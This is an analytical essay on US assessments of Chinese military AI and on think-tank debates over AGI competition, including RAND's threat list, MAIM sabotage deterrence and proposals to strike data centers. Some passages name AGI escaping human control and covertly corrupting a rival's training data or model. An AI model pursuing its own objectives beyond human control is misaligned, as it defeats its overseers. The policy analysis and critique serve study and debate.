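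The PLA first has to acquire civilian technology. Xi Jinping made "military-civil fusion" a national strategy in 2015 and took charge of its main commission in 2017. The state now brings officers, professors and companies together through conferences, research grants, industry associations, state laboratories and industrial parks. Pentagon officials believe this gives the PLA "an opportunity" to put recent private-sector breakthroughs into military systems. At a defense forum in December 2025, Michael said that when Chinese leaders make something a national priority, "they can dictate top down", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China*.

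The PLA may not get the working AI products that China's leaders have ordered. Kania (2018), in *New Frontiers of Chinese Defense Innovation*, saw "considerable challenges" to integrating China's defense and commercial sectors more deeply. Pentagon officials also reported that a shortage of advanced AI chips still constrained Chinese developers in 2024. The developers were working around the shortage by using weaker chips more efficiently, stockpiling, buying through shell companies, building a domestic industry, and acquiring foreign designs and designers. DeepSeek and its parent company had stockpiled about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, and Huawei had used shell companies to obtain about two million chip dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The PLA would have to compete with Chinese companies for any computing power gained in these ways.

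The PLA's main concept for fighting the United States is Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, in which satellites, aircraft, ships and radars would feed data into a single network. AI would speed up decisions by sorting this data and helping staff officers find weak points in the American "operational system", the connections that keep separate forces working together. Commanders would then attack those points with whichever missiles, jammers or hackers were best placed. For example, if software showed that a group of US fighters depended on two refueling planes, a commander could attack those planes instead of the fighters.

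The claimed gain is that Chinese commanders would finish this cycle before American commanders could react. The Department of War also noted obstacles that software won't remove. The PLA has not fought in decades, and its last two generations of doctrine came out 21 years apart, in 1999 and 2020. Officials are almost certain that the PLA is adding AI to its war games, which could give inexperienced officers useful practice. But these games depend on assumptions about how Americans would fight, and wrong assumptions could make Chinese leaders overconfident.

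**Better targeting.** An aircraft carrier can move 30 nautical miles in an hour, so an hour-old satellite picture is of little use to a missile crew. If software finds the carrier in seconds and keeps tracking it, the crew can launch while the position is still accurate. By the end of 2024 China had more than 500 satellites able to collect intelligence, and the PLA was fielding systems that automatically detect and track targets from low orbit. Pentagon officials think Chinese strikes would probably be effective out to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles and could seriously challenge US operations "if realized in sufficient volume", so China's supply of missiles matters as well as its software.

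US military intelligence officials also want faster processing of intelligence for their own forces, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Turns to Automation to Yield Actionable Intel Data*. Lieutenant General Michelle Schmidt, the Army's intelligence chief, said the Army had to see, understand, decide and act faster than any opponent, and pointed to AI that recognizes targets. Her Air Force counterpart, Lieutenant General Max Pearson, described experiments in tracking targets automatically. Greg Ryckman of the Defense Intelligence Agency said the United States still had a technological edge but that rivals were closing the gap with better collection tools.

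The US military's own experience suggests that automating targeting is difficult. In May 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, testified to a House subcommittee about his office's work. He said that the war with Iran was "proving the power and scope" of AI-enabled warfare, and that the remaining question was how to extend it to more than three million users (Stanley 2026). Months later Michael said that US forces still developed targets mostly from intelligence reports, satellite imagery and human investigation. "We're not that sophisticated in doing these kinds of things," he said of AI-generated targets. He was speaking after a US strike had hit an Iranian girls' school and killed more than 100 people, in an operation whose planners had used an AI targeting system. He declined to comment on the strike, according to the Hindustan Times. If the better-funded military with recent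 combat experience is still at this stage, there is reason to doubt that the PLA has automated its targeting.

AI would let China use more of its drones at once. China already builds them in huge numbers, but one operator can fly only a few by remote control, and an enemy can jam the link. In a true swarm, the drones would share what they see, divide up the targets and carry on without the operator, so a defender would run out of time or ammunition.

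At the Zhuhai Airshow in November 2024, China showed truck-mounted drone launchers, aircraft that release swarms, and a model of a two-seat J-20 fighter meant to control drones. But Pentagon officials described the advertised AI as "aspirational" or as modest and narrow. China's developmental drones generally still needed people to program fixed targets, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions. *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020) had warned that outsiders would find it hard to judge how sophisticated such weapons were. According to The Cipher Brief's more alarming account of the 2026 threat assessment, China is deploying autonomous drones "at speed" and building swarms into its doctrine. China may have advanced since the Pentagon officials gave their description, but a military can also add swarms to its doctrine before it has working ones.

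The evidence is strongest for **cyber operations**, because Chinese hackers are already inside American networks. In the campaign known as Volt Typhoon, they broke into US critical infrastructure, apparently so they could disrupt it in a crisis. AI could help them map a network, write convincing messages to trick employees, and improve the commands they use once inside. Pentagon officials reported that hackers linked to the Chinese state had used it for all three by 2024.

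In a war over Taiwan, the hackers might shut down a gas pipeline or slow the movement of US troops. Officials estimated that China could cause local disruption "for days to weeks" at a minimum, and thought it would aim to keep the United States out of the fight. Such disruption would be serious, but far less so than the disarming first strike in Mitre's "wonder weapon" scenario.

In a July talk at the Lexington Institute, a think tank, Sutton (2026), who runs cyber policy at the Pentagon, called AI "a powerful force multiplier" for adversaries' operations. She asked that American technology be designed for security and resilience from the start. Jen Easterly, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency, pointed out that the underlying threats existed before AI drew attention and that AI increases their speed and scale, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*. Better defenses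 would therefore help against Chinese hackers whether or not China makes a breakthrough.

**Influence operations.** In the 2024 edition of their China report, Pentagon officials said language models might help the PLA write believable foreign content. Chinese military researchers had complained that they lacked people with the necessary language skills and cultural knowledge. A model could supply both, and produce fake audio and video with less human work, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). During exercises around Taiwan in 2024, China tried to make people less willing to resist by using accounts posing as Taiwanese citizens to exaggerate the PLA's strength and suggest that Japan and the United States would not help.

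These examples show that China runs such campaigns, but not that AI makes them more persuasive. US attention to the subject has also changed for reasons unrelated to China. The intelligence agencies' 2025 threat assessment said the PLA probably planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate people, according to Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US*. A year later, the agencies left out AI disinformation, as Defense One noted. The PLA probably hadn't lost interest in that time, but Gabbard had announced plans to wind down the intelligence center that tracked foreign influence campaigns.

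### How "intelligentized warfare" changed in the Pentagon's reports

Intelligentized warfare is the Chinese military's term for war in which AI is used throughout command, intelligence and weapons. Chinese strategists treat it as a third stage of modernization, after the adoption of machines and then computer networks. Kania wrote in 2021 that the term was hard to define precisely, that Chinese military authors used it inconsistently, and that her own understanding of it had changed since 2017.

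In the Pentagon's reports from around 2020, officials mostly explained Chinese military theory. They wrote that Chinese strategists expected AI, big data and uncrewed systems to bring about a new kind of war, and that Beijing aimed to speed up "intelligentization" by 2027. In the 2022 edition they added Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, a Chinese concept that gives AI a specific role in a campaign against US forces. In the 2024 edition, which ran to nearly 200 pages according to Biometric Update's *China’s use of AI, biometrics pose significant, persistent threats, DOD says*, they also discussed generative AI and the Chinese companies developing it.

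The report's 2025 edition covers language models and chips in much more detail than earlier editions. But it also describes the PLA as "still developing" its theory, doctrine and operational concepts for intelligentized warfare, and as experimenting with different tools. So Chinese models had improved quickly, but the Chinese military had not yet decided how to fight with them. This is the report's most useful finding for anyone worried about a sudden breakthrough, because the PLA would still have to work out how to use a new model.

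Comparing the editions has limits. Erickson (2025) pointed out in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* that officials concentrated on new developments that year and left out earlier analysis and general background. A topic may therefore have shrunk or disappeared only because there was nothing new to report. The preface also became more conciliatory, anticipating the January 2026 defense strategy, but the chapters after it still describe a PLA preparing to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027.

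### What senior officials said, and what they wanted

Officials and officers usually sound more alarmed in speeches and interviews than in the reports. An early example is General Charles Q. Brown's short paper "Accelerate Change or Lose", published in August 2020, just after he became chief of staff of the Air Force. Brown warned that the service could lose a major war if it kept its existing habits, because China and Russia had studied how Americans fight. He asked for faster decisions, less bureaucracy, and help from Congress and industry with difficult choices about what to keep and what to retire. He was writing about the whole Air Force, and Chinese AI was not his main evidence.

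Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's former and first chief software officer, went much further. He resigned in September 2021, complaining that the Pentagon put inexperienced officers in charge of software and would not fund work it called a priority. In an interview with the *Financial Times* that October, he said the United States had no fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years, and that in his opinion it was "already over". He blamed slow procurement, Google's reluctance to work with the Pentagon, and long debates about AI ethics. He later said he had been warning of a defeat the United States could still avoid.

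Chaillan wanted money and competent managers for software, although his claim, taken literally, would be a reason to give up or do something desperate. He then founded a company that sells AI tools to the government. He knew the Pentagon's computer systems firsthand, so his complaints about them deserve more weight than his forecast about China, for which he offered little public evidence. As of 2026, the Pentagon's technology chief thinks the United States is ahead.

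Michael describes AI as a race with one winner. "There is no prize for second place in the global race for AI dominance," he said in a statement on the Department of War's AI website, adding that AI was "America's next Manifest Destiny". He was speaking about the launch of GenAI.mil, an office tool, in December 2025. A month earlier he had announced six technology priorities, including applied AI, hypersonic weapons and directed energy, and said, "This is how the War Department wins wars", according to CDO Magazine. Both times he was asking people to develop or adopt technology faster.

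He spoke more carefully in autumn 2026, at a *Wall Street Journal* conference in California. He said the United States had more data centers and better chips than China, but that drone warfare in Ukraine had caught the Pentagon "flat-footed". By his count, the US stockpile had since grown from about 1,000 drones to about 500,000, while Ukraine expected to build eight to ten million in a year. He wanted the Pentagon to imagine the next war before it started. The weakness he described was a failure to buy cheap drones, which would exist even if Chinese AI did not improve.

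Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, joined Michael on a panel at the December forum, the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025), whose subtitle includes "Competitive Advantage Over China." In 2024, Paparo described his best-known idea, which is to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invades. The plan needs thousands of autonomous drones to delay the invasion for about a month while other US forces arrive, and he would use them only after a Chinese attack had begun.

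Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan made the clearest objection to the language of these speeches. He had spent years bringing AI into the military, first running Project Maven and then as the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He refused to call the contest with China an "arms race" and preferred "strategic competition". He also said he didn't want America's adversaries to have a fully AI-enabled force if the United States did not. But he asked for steady adoption, with testing, and opposed letting AI into decisions about nuclear weapons.

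His choice of words matters in practice because in an arms race each side buys weapons in response to the other, and a commander who stops to fix an unreliable system appears to be falling behind, whereas a competitor can take the time to fix it. AI is also a general technology with uses in logistics, medicine and office work, so counting Chinese models as if they were missiles is a poor way to measure the danger.

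### Is the threat language mainly about budgets?

A cynical reader might conclude that officials describe Chinese AI as frightening because they want money, and some of the evidence fits. In May 2026, Emil Michael appeared before a House subcommittee to discuss the department's "science and technology posture" (Michael, 2026, *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*). Five days later he appeared before a Senate subcommittee with research officials from the Army, Navy and Air Force. Senator Joni Ernst opened that hearing, which was on research programs, by listing the threats from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026).

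Officials often point out weaknesses in Chinese AI, which they would have good reason to avoid if money were their main motive. In the 2025 China report they dismissed much of the AI on show at Zhuhai and described China's chip shortage in detail. Michael and Stanley both say that the United States is ahead. The warnings have not reliably led to more funding either. The Cipher Brief found that Washington kept calling AI a national security imperative while trimming agencies and funding that would support it. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, expected the intelligence agencies' findings to put pressure on the government to reconsider its cuts to research. Officials may have asked for money and failed to get it, but cutting research while intelligence agencies warn about China is not consistent with a well-organized budget campaign by the administration.

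US officials and officers ask for speed more than for money. Brown wanted faster decisions, Schmidt faster targeting, and Michael faster adoption of commercial AI. Such changes can cost little, and officials direct these requests as much at their own bureaucracy as at Congress. Citing China helps their case because it gives reluctant offices a deadline.

Officials also cite China as a reason to oppose limits on AI at home. On September 23, 2026, hours before Xi Jinping was due in the United States, Stanley rejected calls to slow the development of advanced AI. Several heads of AI companies had just backed a slower pace, and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill to pause development until safeguards were in place. Stanley acknowledged AI's risks but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. He asked for continued development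 and closer work with American companies.

With this phrase, he assumes that China would carry on if the United States slowed down. That is a fair objection to a pause by one country, but a weaker one to a pause that both countries agree to, which is what Sanders wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate. By using the word "disarmament," he also treats every advanced model as a weapon, including those used to write contracts.

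A recently departed US official used nearly the same phrase to criticize the Pentagon. In 2026 the department restricted use of products from the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The former official said that giving up Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software flaws, would be like "unilateral disarmament", according to the Hindustan Times, which drew on *New York Times* reporting. People on opposite sides of a dispute about AI policy can thus cite the same threat from China.

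### Has anyone in office asked for force?

None of these serving officials publicly asked for an attack on Chinese laboratories, chip factories or data centers. They asked for American programs, including Paparo's drones, which are meant to stop an invasion fleet. The Pentagon also promised talks with the PLA in its China report.

Two reports bear more directly on the use of force. The National Security Agency is using Mythos to look for weaknesses in foreign networks, including China's, and is testing whether the model could break into highly protected ones. Such access could be used for either spying or a cyberattack. The reporting does not indicate that the agency is targeting Chinese AI projects or has permission to damage them. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, said that the comparison of AI with "digital nuclear weapons" was not misplaced. He was not reported to have requested anything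 when he said this. But the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear program the year before, so the comparison could support an argument for force even if Ratcliffe did not intend one.

Officials' silence about sabotage or a strike is weak evidence about classified plans, since a public call for either would warn Beijing and alarm allies. It is better evidence about the purpose of their public warnings, which they have used to push the Pentagon to move faster, defend its programs and resist restrictions.

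## What do defense think tanks advise if China reaches AGI first?

Researchers at US defense think tanks have written about sabotaging or bombing Chinese AI projects, which serving officials avoid discussing in public. Few recommend it. If China reaches AGI first, or looks close, they mostly advise preparing by tracking Chinese progress, adopting AI faster, stealing the Chinese design, hardening American networks and talking to Beijing. They disagree mainly about whether the first owner of AGI would gain an irreversible lead.

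A December 2025 commentary (CNAS, 2025) placed two proposals at opposite ends of this debate: an AGI "Manhattan Project", a crash program like the one that built the atomic bomb, and the use of military force to stop anyone from building AGI. The commentary advised starting from humility, because no one knows whether AGI is possible. The two camps were still far enough apart a few months later that RAND's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) offered "a diagnosis and prescription".

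### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre began his Senate testimony in March 2025 by asking what the government would do if an AI company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. Mitre thought the government should already be planning for this, and he described five problems to plan for, which he and his RAND colleague Joel Predd had set out in a paper the month before.

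The best-known idea is the "wonder weapon", with its "splendid first cyber strike". Mitre defined the strike as one that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate with a cyberattack. The enemy would still have its missiles and submarines unless the attacker could also disable the systems that control them, and that exception would matter greatly in a war with China.

AGI might also change the balance of power more slowly, as armed forces adopt it. For example, if AI made submarines much easier to find, countries that rely on hiding them would lose an advantage, no matter who built the AI. Mitre told the Senate that the history of military innovation suggests adopting a technology well matters more than reaching it first. That is a reason to doubt that a Chinese breakthrough would settle the contest, though he also gave a reason to worry about one.

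Two of his other problems have little to do with China, because they would be dangerous even if an American company built the AGI. It could act as a "malicious mentor" that teaches amateurs to build dangerous weapons, or it could escape human control and pursue its own objectives.

Mitre's last problem was instability caused by the race itself. He warned that governments would act on their beliefs about a rival's AI and intentions, and that a mistake could lead them to adopt "preemptive strategies". A US president might then order an attack to stop an AGI that China was nowhere near building. Chinese leaders could make the same mistake about an American laboratory.

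These problems need different policies. Racing ahead might protect the United States from a Chinese wonder weapon, but it would make the instability worse and leave less time to prevent a loss of control. Mitre suggested using the five problems as a checklist for the next National Defense Strategy, but he did not recommend a way to balance them, and he did not ask for force. The strategy Hegseth issued ten months later mentions AI only once, so it would do badly against that checklist.

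RAND and Perry World House, a policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, later commissioned a set of papers on the subject, collected in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* most directly challenges the idea of a wonder weapon. It argues that an AI might be much better at cyberwar than any human team and still leave the enemy able to fight. Russia had strong reason to use its best cyberweapons against Ukraine, yet it never came close to disabling Ukrainian society. Engineers also keep some critical systems off outside networks, and an AGI would have no reliable way to reach those.

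Ukraine is an imperfect test, because Russia's hackers were human and a wonder weapon is supposed to be far better. The point about isolated systems is stronger, because it depends on a physical barrier. Saboteurs have crossed such a barrier before, when they got the Stuxnet worm into an isolated Iranian nuclear plant, probably on a memory stick. But disarming China would require reaching almost every important system on the same day, which is much harder than reaching one plant after years of work.

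Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that AGI would cause strategic surprise only if its uses were transparent and part of real military capabilities. On this view, AGI would change security mostly through information, such as instructions for building weapons of mass destruction. This danger is closer to Mitre's malicious mentor than to his wonder weapon, and striking China would not remove it.

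### A memo for winning

The Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded after his AI commission closed, had no such doubts about racing. In January 2025 it published a memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, on how to "win" the AGI competition with China. The group promised that winning would bring American "dominance for the next century".

The memo's evidence for urgency was mixed. The United States had the best-performing models, and its private AI investment in 2023 was almost nine times China's. But China generated about twice as much electricity as the United States in 2022, and the memo rated the Communist Party as better organized to pursue AGI because two Beijing research institutes openly aimed at AGI while Washington had no national program with that name. Two institutes are weak evidence for this, since most of the leading laboratories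 were American companies. The memo also expected "the next level of AGI" within the year, citing a blog post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and an article by the Project's own head, Ylli Bajraktari.

The Project wanted several government "moonshots" at once. One would be a large AGI computing cluster on a military base in the Washington region. A general would run it, on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the program that hurried Covid vaccines into production. A steering committee would report directly to the president for six months. A national bank would lend money for data centers and power.

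It also recommended that the National Security Council draw up an "AGI attack framework", a list of ways the president could "destroy, disrupt, or delay" any AGI that is "weaponized" against the United States. Its examples of weaponization were AI used to make biological weapons, run cyberattacks without human direction, and spread propaganda to Americans.

Most of that wording describes self-defense, since an AI already attacking American networks is a legitimate target. But "delay" suggests attacking a system still in development, because one already in use can't be delayed. The memo sets no test for when an AI counts as "weaponized", and by including propaganda it puts the threshold very low. A future official could cite the same sentence to justify blocking a cyberattack or bombing a laboratory. The rest of the security advice is more conventional: export controls, better protection of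 American models, and work with other countries on shared norms.

If AGI would bring a century of dominance, China has a strong reason to stop a US moonshot. Schmidt raised this objection himself in March 2025, two months after the memo, when he co-wrote a paper warning that an American Manhattan Project for AGI would invite Chinese sabotage. The paper introduced the concept of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

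### "Superpowers and AGI"

*Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on August 27, 2026, became the most notorious document in this debate, although much of it is skeptical. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific program and advised Joe Biden on national security when Biden was vice president.

Stokes did not predict AGI. He asked readers to suppose that it exists or is about to, and then worked out what would follow for the United States and China, in what he called "informed speculation". He identified five ways in which AGI could change the balance between them:

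- It could speed up economic growth and increase what a country can produce.
- It could give one country more influence over the information that people around the world see.
- It could produce new military capabilities.
- It could escape control on a large scale.
- It could have political effects that follow from all of these.

The list includes ways to lose power as well as gain it. A country that reached AGI first and then lost control of it might have been better off coming second.

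Stokes also doubted that AGI would bring dominance by itself. It would have to perform specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. If a Chinese AGI designed a better anti-ship missile, the PLA would still need factories, explosives, test ranges and trained crews. China would also gain little if human engineers could have designed a missile nearly as good for less money.

Stokes then divided the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, only one has it, and both have it. The case for a preventive attack would be strongest when China was on the verge, because a later attack would face a more capable enemy. But Stokes warned that the phases might be hard to tell apart if AGI emerges unobserved. American leaders could miss the period in which an attack was supposed to work, or perceive such a period when none existed.

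Stokes was also unsure how hard China is trying to reach AGI. After looking at Chinese policy in four ways, he called it "a messy and still-developing mix". AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but Chinese developers do not organize their work around it as Silicon Valley does, and may never do so. This undercuts the assumption in the Special Competitive Studies Project's memo that both governments are running the same race. A surprise is still possible, and Stokes pointed to Chinese strength in robotics as one possible source of a breakthrough.

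Most of Stokes's nine recommendations would fit any report on technology competition. He wanted the United States to pursue both near-term and long-term AI, keep American technology out of Chinese projects, track the chips and other inputs that AGI would need, offer other countries a democratic alternative, and help societies adjust to the disruption. He also asked for diplomatic channels with allies and with China, with AGI on the agenda. Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to arrange further talks, so this proposal had some chance of being adopted. Stokes argued that rivalry and coordination would both continue, and that officials would have to manage the tension between them because they could not eliminate it.

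Two recommendations deal directly with China getting ahead. One is to run the exercise on intervening against a Chinese AGI project, and the other is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. Stokes considered theft justified by China's alleged record of stealing American technology, but he noted that US intelligence agencies had for decades not been organized to collect technical secrets.

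The theft proposal weakens any argument for bombing. If American spies could copy a Chinese AGI within months, China's lead would be short, and Washington would have much less reason to start a war over it. Stealing the model might also be easier than destroying it, because spies would need only one copy, while an attacker would have to find and destroy all of them.

### From an exercise to "Bomb Chinese data centers"

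Stokes did write that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltrating or hacking its facilities. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, took the laggard to be the United States. The term fits either country, because in one of Stokes's phases only one of the two states has AGI, and he did not assume it would be China.

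He thought cyber sabotage might not provoke large-scale retaliation, because governments already treat such attacks to some extent as normal behavior short of war, according to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news report. He said data centers "can be bombed with conventional munitions", but called this option "the most dangerous", as quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. He added that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China had never crossed.

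He discussed this but did not advise it. He recommended that officials study the feasibility of diplomatic, intelligence, cyber and military measures, and rehearse the decision. At an online event on September 3, he went somewhat further, saying that agencies including the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. The military options he wanted them to consider included preventive strikes before China had AGI. They would have to decide which buildings to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war.

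Stokes did not call for bombing China, but his proposal goes beyond discussion. Once an agency has chosen targets and agreed on a standard of evidence, the president has a new option, and leaders in a crisis tend to pick from the options in front of them. The same preparation could also show that an attack would be hopeless. If planners can't find the right data centers, or can't say how China would respond, it is far better to learn this in an exercise. Whether the exercise would encourage or discourage an attack depends largely on whether its designers let the players fail.

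The headlines dropped most of these distinctions. The *South China Morning Post*, which broke the story, wrote in its headline that the United States was "urged to consider" strikes. Wilkins, who relied partly on that article, kept "consider" in his headline but opened with a joke about bombing the data centers "to smithereens". TechRadar's headline omitted the word. On September 4 it was also missing from the title of *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in the AI incident database of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The entry's AI-written summary calls the strikes a "recommendation". By contrast, CNAS (2026) presented the report in its newsletter as a study of how AGI would affect competition with China, alongside an argument by Stokes and a colleague, Remler, that Trump and Xi should discuss military AI.

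Even so, some of the critics had good points. TechRadar's writer asked how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centers. If self-preservation justifies such an attack, it does so for both countries, and China would have reason to strike first because the United States is ahead. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, said that hitting data centers for what they might do in future would be "the height of recklessness". Dir.bg's reporter complained that Stokes had not considered how China would probably respond. Stokes did mention the danger of general war, but listed the options without a Chinese response to each, which makes the milder ones look safer than they may be.

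China's state press reacted furiously. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper published in English and Chinese, called the report "highly inflammatory" and said that talk of attacking civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stressed how close CNAS is to the government. Kurt Campbell, who helped found CNAS, later coordinated White House policy on the Indo-Pacific, and the newspaper warned that extreme ideas could reach the government the same way. It saw the report as a sign that efforts to hold back Chinese technology had turned from disputes over rules into "fantasies of force".

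The editorial also misread Stokes in at least one place. He said that policymakers should "work backwards from the science to the policy implications", and the editorial took this as a confession that he had wanted to influence policy from the start. He was comparing AGI to nuclear weapons, which earlier officials had to understand before they could make policy about them. Nearly every think tank also wants to influence policy, and few would try to hide it.

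The editorial shows a risk of rehearsing an attack in public, though it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe because it was aimed partly at foreigners. Americans who know CNAS can tell that this was an exercise and not a plan, but readers in Beijing have reason to ask why a former White House official wants the Pentagon to start gathering evidence. If Chinese planners conclude that strikes are possible, they are likely to hide and disperse their most advanced projects, which would make American estimates of Chinese progress even less certain.

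### MAIM: sabotage as deterrence

Schmidt's co-authors on the MAIM paper were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts. None of the three worked for a defense think tank, but defense analysts have argued about their idea ever since. Their paper concerns superintelligence, which goes beyond AGI. Delaney defines it in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* as a system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field.

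Their reasoning starts with two ways a rival's project could end. The rival may lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or it may keep control and hold a weapon that nobody else can match. Both outcomes threaten other states' survival, so those states will disable the project before either can happen. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says, "Superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities." Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought disabling a project would be fairly easy because training a frontier model takes enormous data centers, power supplies and cooling equipment. On this reasoning, no government will try for dominance once every government understands that its own attempt would be disabled too.

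The United States leads in AI, so the likeliest target today would be American. Imagine that Washington announces a crash program to build superintelligence at a single site in Texas. Under MAIM, China could respond in stages:

1. **Espionage.** Chinese spies find out who works at the site, what equipment it depends on and how far the project has got.
2. **Covert sabotage.** An insider or a hacker corrupts the training data or the model itself. The finished AI performs badly, and the engineers may blame their own mistakes.
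3. **Open cyberattack.** Hackers shut down the cooling system or a nearby power plant. The Americans now know that somebody has attacked them.
4. **Strikes on the data center.** China uses missiles or other weapons against the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that governments would probably not need to go this far.
5. **Wider hostilities.** China threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

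"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. To keep this deterrence stable, it recommends that governments tell each other how they would escalate, build large data centers far from cities, and let rivals see enough of each other's projects to prevent panic. It also advises against an American Manhattan Project for AI, arguing that China would probably notice it and respond.

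MAIM is therefore partly an argument for restraint at home, but it is also the most developed public case for attacking a rival's AI project before the rival has harmed anyone. Its wording on this point has varied. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a version posted on an online forum, says governments "may preventively sabotage" competing projects, while another version says they "threaten to sabotage" them. Nobody attacks if a threat works, but if governments expect to sabotage each other routinely, attacks become normal, and a government that ought to be deterred may already be under attack.

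### Objections to MAIM

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticized MAIM within weeks. One of their main points was that it works differently from the nuclear deterrence it is named after. In the Cold War, each superpower threatened to retaliate if the other launched its missiles. Anyone can recognize a launch, and a state that refrained from launching was safe. Under MAIM, a government threatens to attack a research project because of what the project might produce. It has to decide for itself when the research has become intolerable, and act early.

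Satellites can photograph a data center but can't show what model engineers are training inside or how well it works, so a government could miss a dangerous project or sabotage a harmless one. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that counting chips and buildings could also mislead, since DeepSeek had just produced a strong model with less computing power than outsiders expected.

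Better intelligence would not settle when sabotage is justified. Under MAIM, states would sabotage a rival's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", but every leading AI company tries to build the best model in the world, and several American officials have publicly promised dominance. If such a promise were enough to justify sabotage, China could already have begun it.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to such critics later in 2025. They argued that deterrence has often worked without exact limits, as nuclear powers have never defined every act that would make them retaliate. They also proposed a more specific warning sign: a project in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and improve each other faster than people can follow. In their view, the threat of sabotage would push rivals to accept inspections, which would reduce the uncertainty.

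The reply deals fairly well with the question of limits but is less convincing on detection, because a company can automate its research gradually without visibly changing its buildings. Companies in both countries already use AI to write much of their code, and it isn't obvious when a foreign spy should report that people are no longer in charge. Inspections would help, but states that expect sabotage have a strong reason to keep inspectors out, since an inspector who can confirm that a site is harmless can also learn how to disable it.

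Sabotage may also achieve less than MAIM requires. Even widespread attacks on computing hardware would probably delay a large country by only a few years, partly because its government could seize the surviving chips and give them to one project. The delay is useful if the two sides negotiate during it, but otherwise the attacked country resumes work, resentful and with better defenses and greater secrecy.

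Escalation is the most serious danger. China's most advanced data centers are on its own territory. *Data Center Warfare*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, notes that a location inside a large country protects such sites from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". That location also makes an attack more dangerous, because an air strike would hit the homeland of a nuclear power. The stages of MAIM also assume that both governments interpret each step the same way. An American official might intend a power cut at a data center as a limited warning, but a Chinese commander who saw a whole province lose power might take it for the start of a war.

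A verified agreement to limit AI would reduce the need for threats, but some defense analysts reject that as well. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against such an agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank best known for its work on nuclear weapons. They start from the observation that AI can greatly increase a state's power, which is why both countries invest so heavily in it. This explains why neither would want to give it up, but it is a weaker argument against limits that bind both, because the more powerful AI becomes, the more each side would gain from restricting the other. Analysts who dismiss arms control are not asking for an attack, but if Washington followed their advice, it would have one fewer alternative to an attack in a crisis.

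### Riding it out

In April 2026, Mueller and a coauthor, Frelinger, proposed a different plan. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to survive a dangerous transition to AGI, regardless of who gets there first. The paper states that this is not a way to win the race or slow it down.

They drew on developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. The most familiar is the ability to "ride out" an attack. In the 1950s a surprise raid might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, so commanders had reason to launch at the first sign of trouble. Once missile submarines and hardened silos ensured that enough weapons would survive, a president could wait, check whether a warning was real and still retaliate. Soviet leaders then had less to gain from striking first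 and less reason to fear that the Americans would.

Frelinger and Mueller would apply this to AI in two ways. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, perhaps with spare computing power in several places, backup electricity and protected copies of important models, so that sabotage could not easily stop its progress. It would also develop ways to counter the military capabilities that AI might give a rival, and update them as those capabilities changed. Countermeasures against a cyberweapon could include isolated command systems and a way to keep fighting when networks fail. The Modern War Institute's analysis supports the concern about resilience. The institute warns that a few dozen very large data centers could come to support a significant share of economic activity.

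The United States can follow this advice without knowing how close China is to AGI. Backup power and isolated networks help against the hackers who are already inside American infrastructure, so they would be useful even if AGI never arrived. An attack on a Chinese data center makes sense only if the intelligence is accurate, the timing is right and China responds with restraint. The most important facts about AGI will probably remain uncertain, which is a strong practical reason to begin with resilience.

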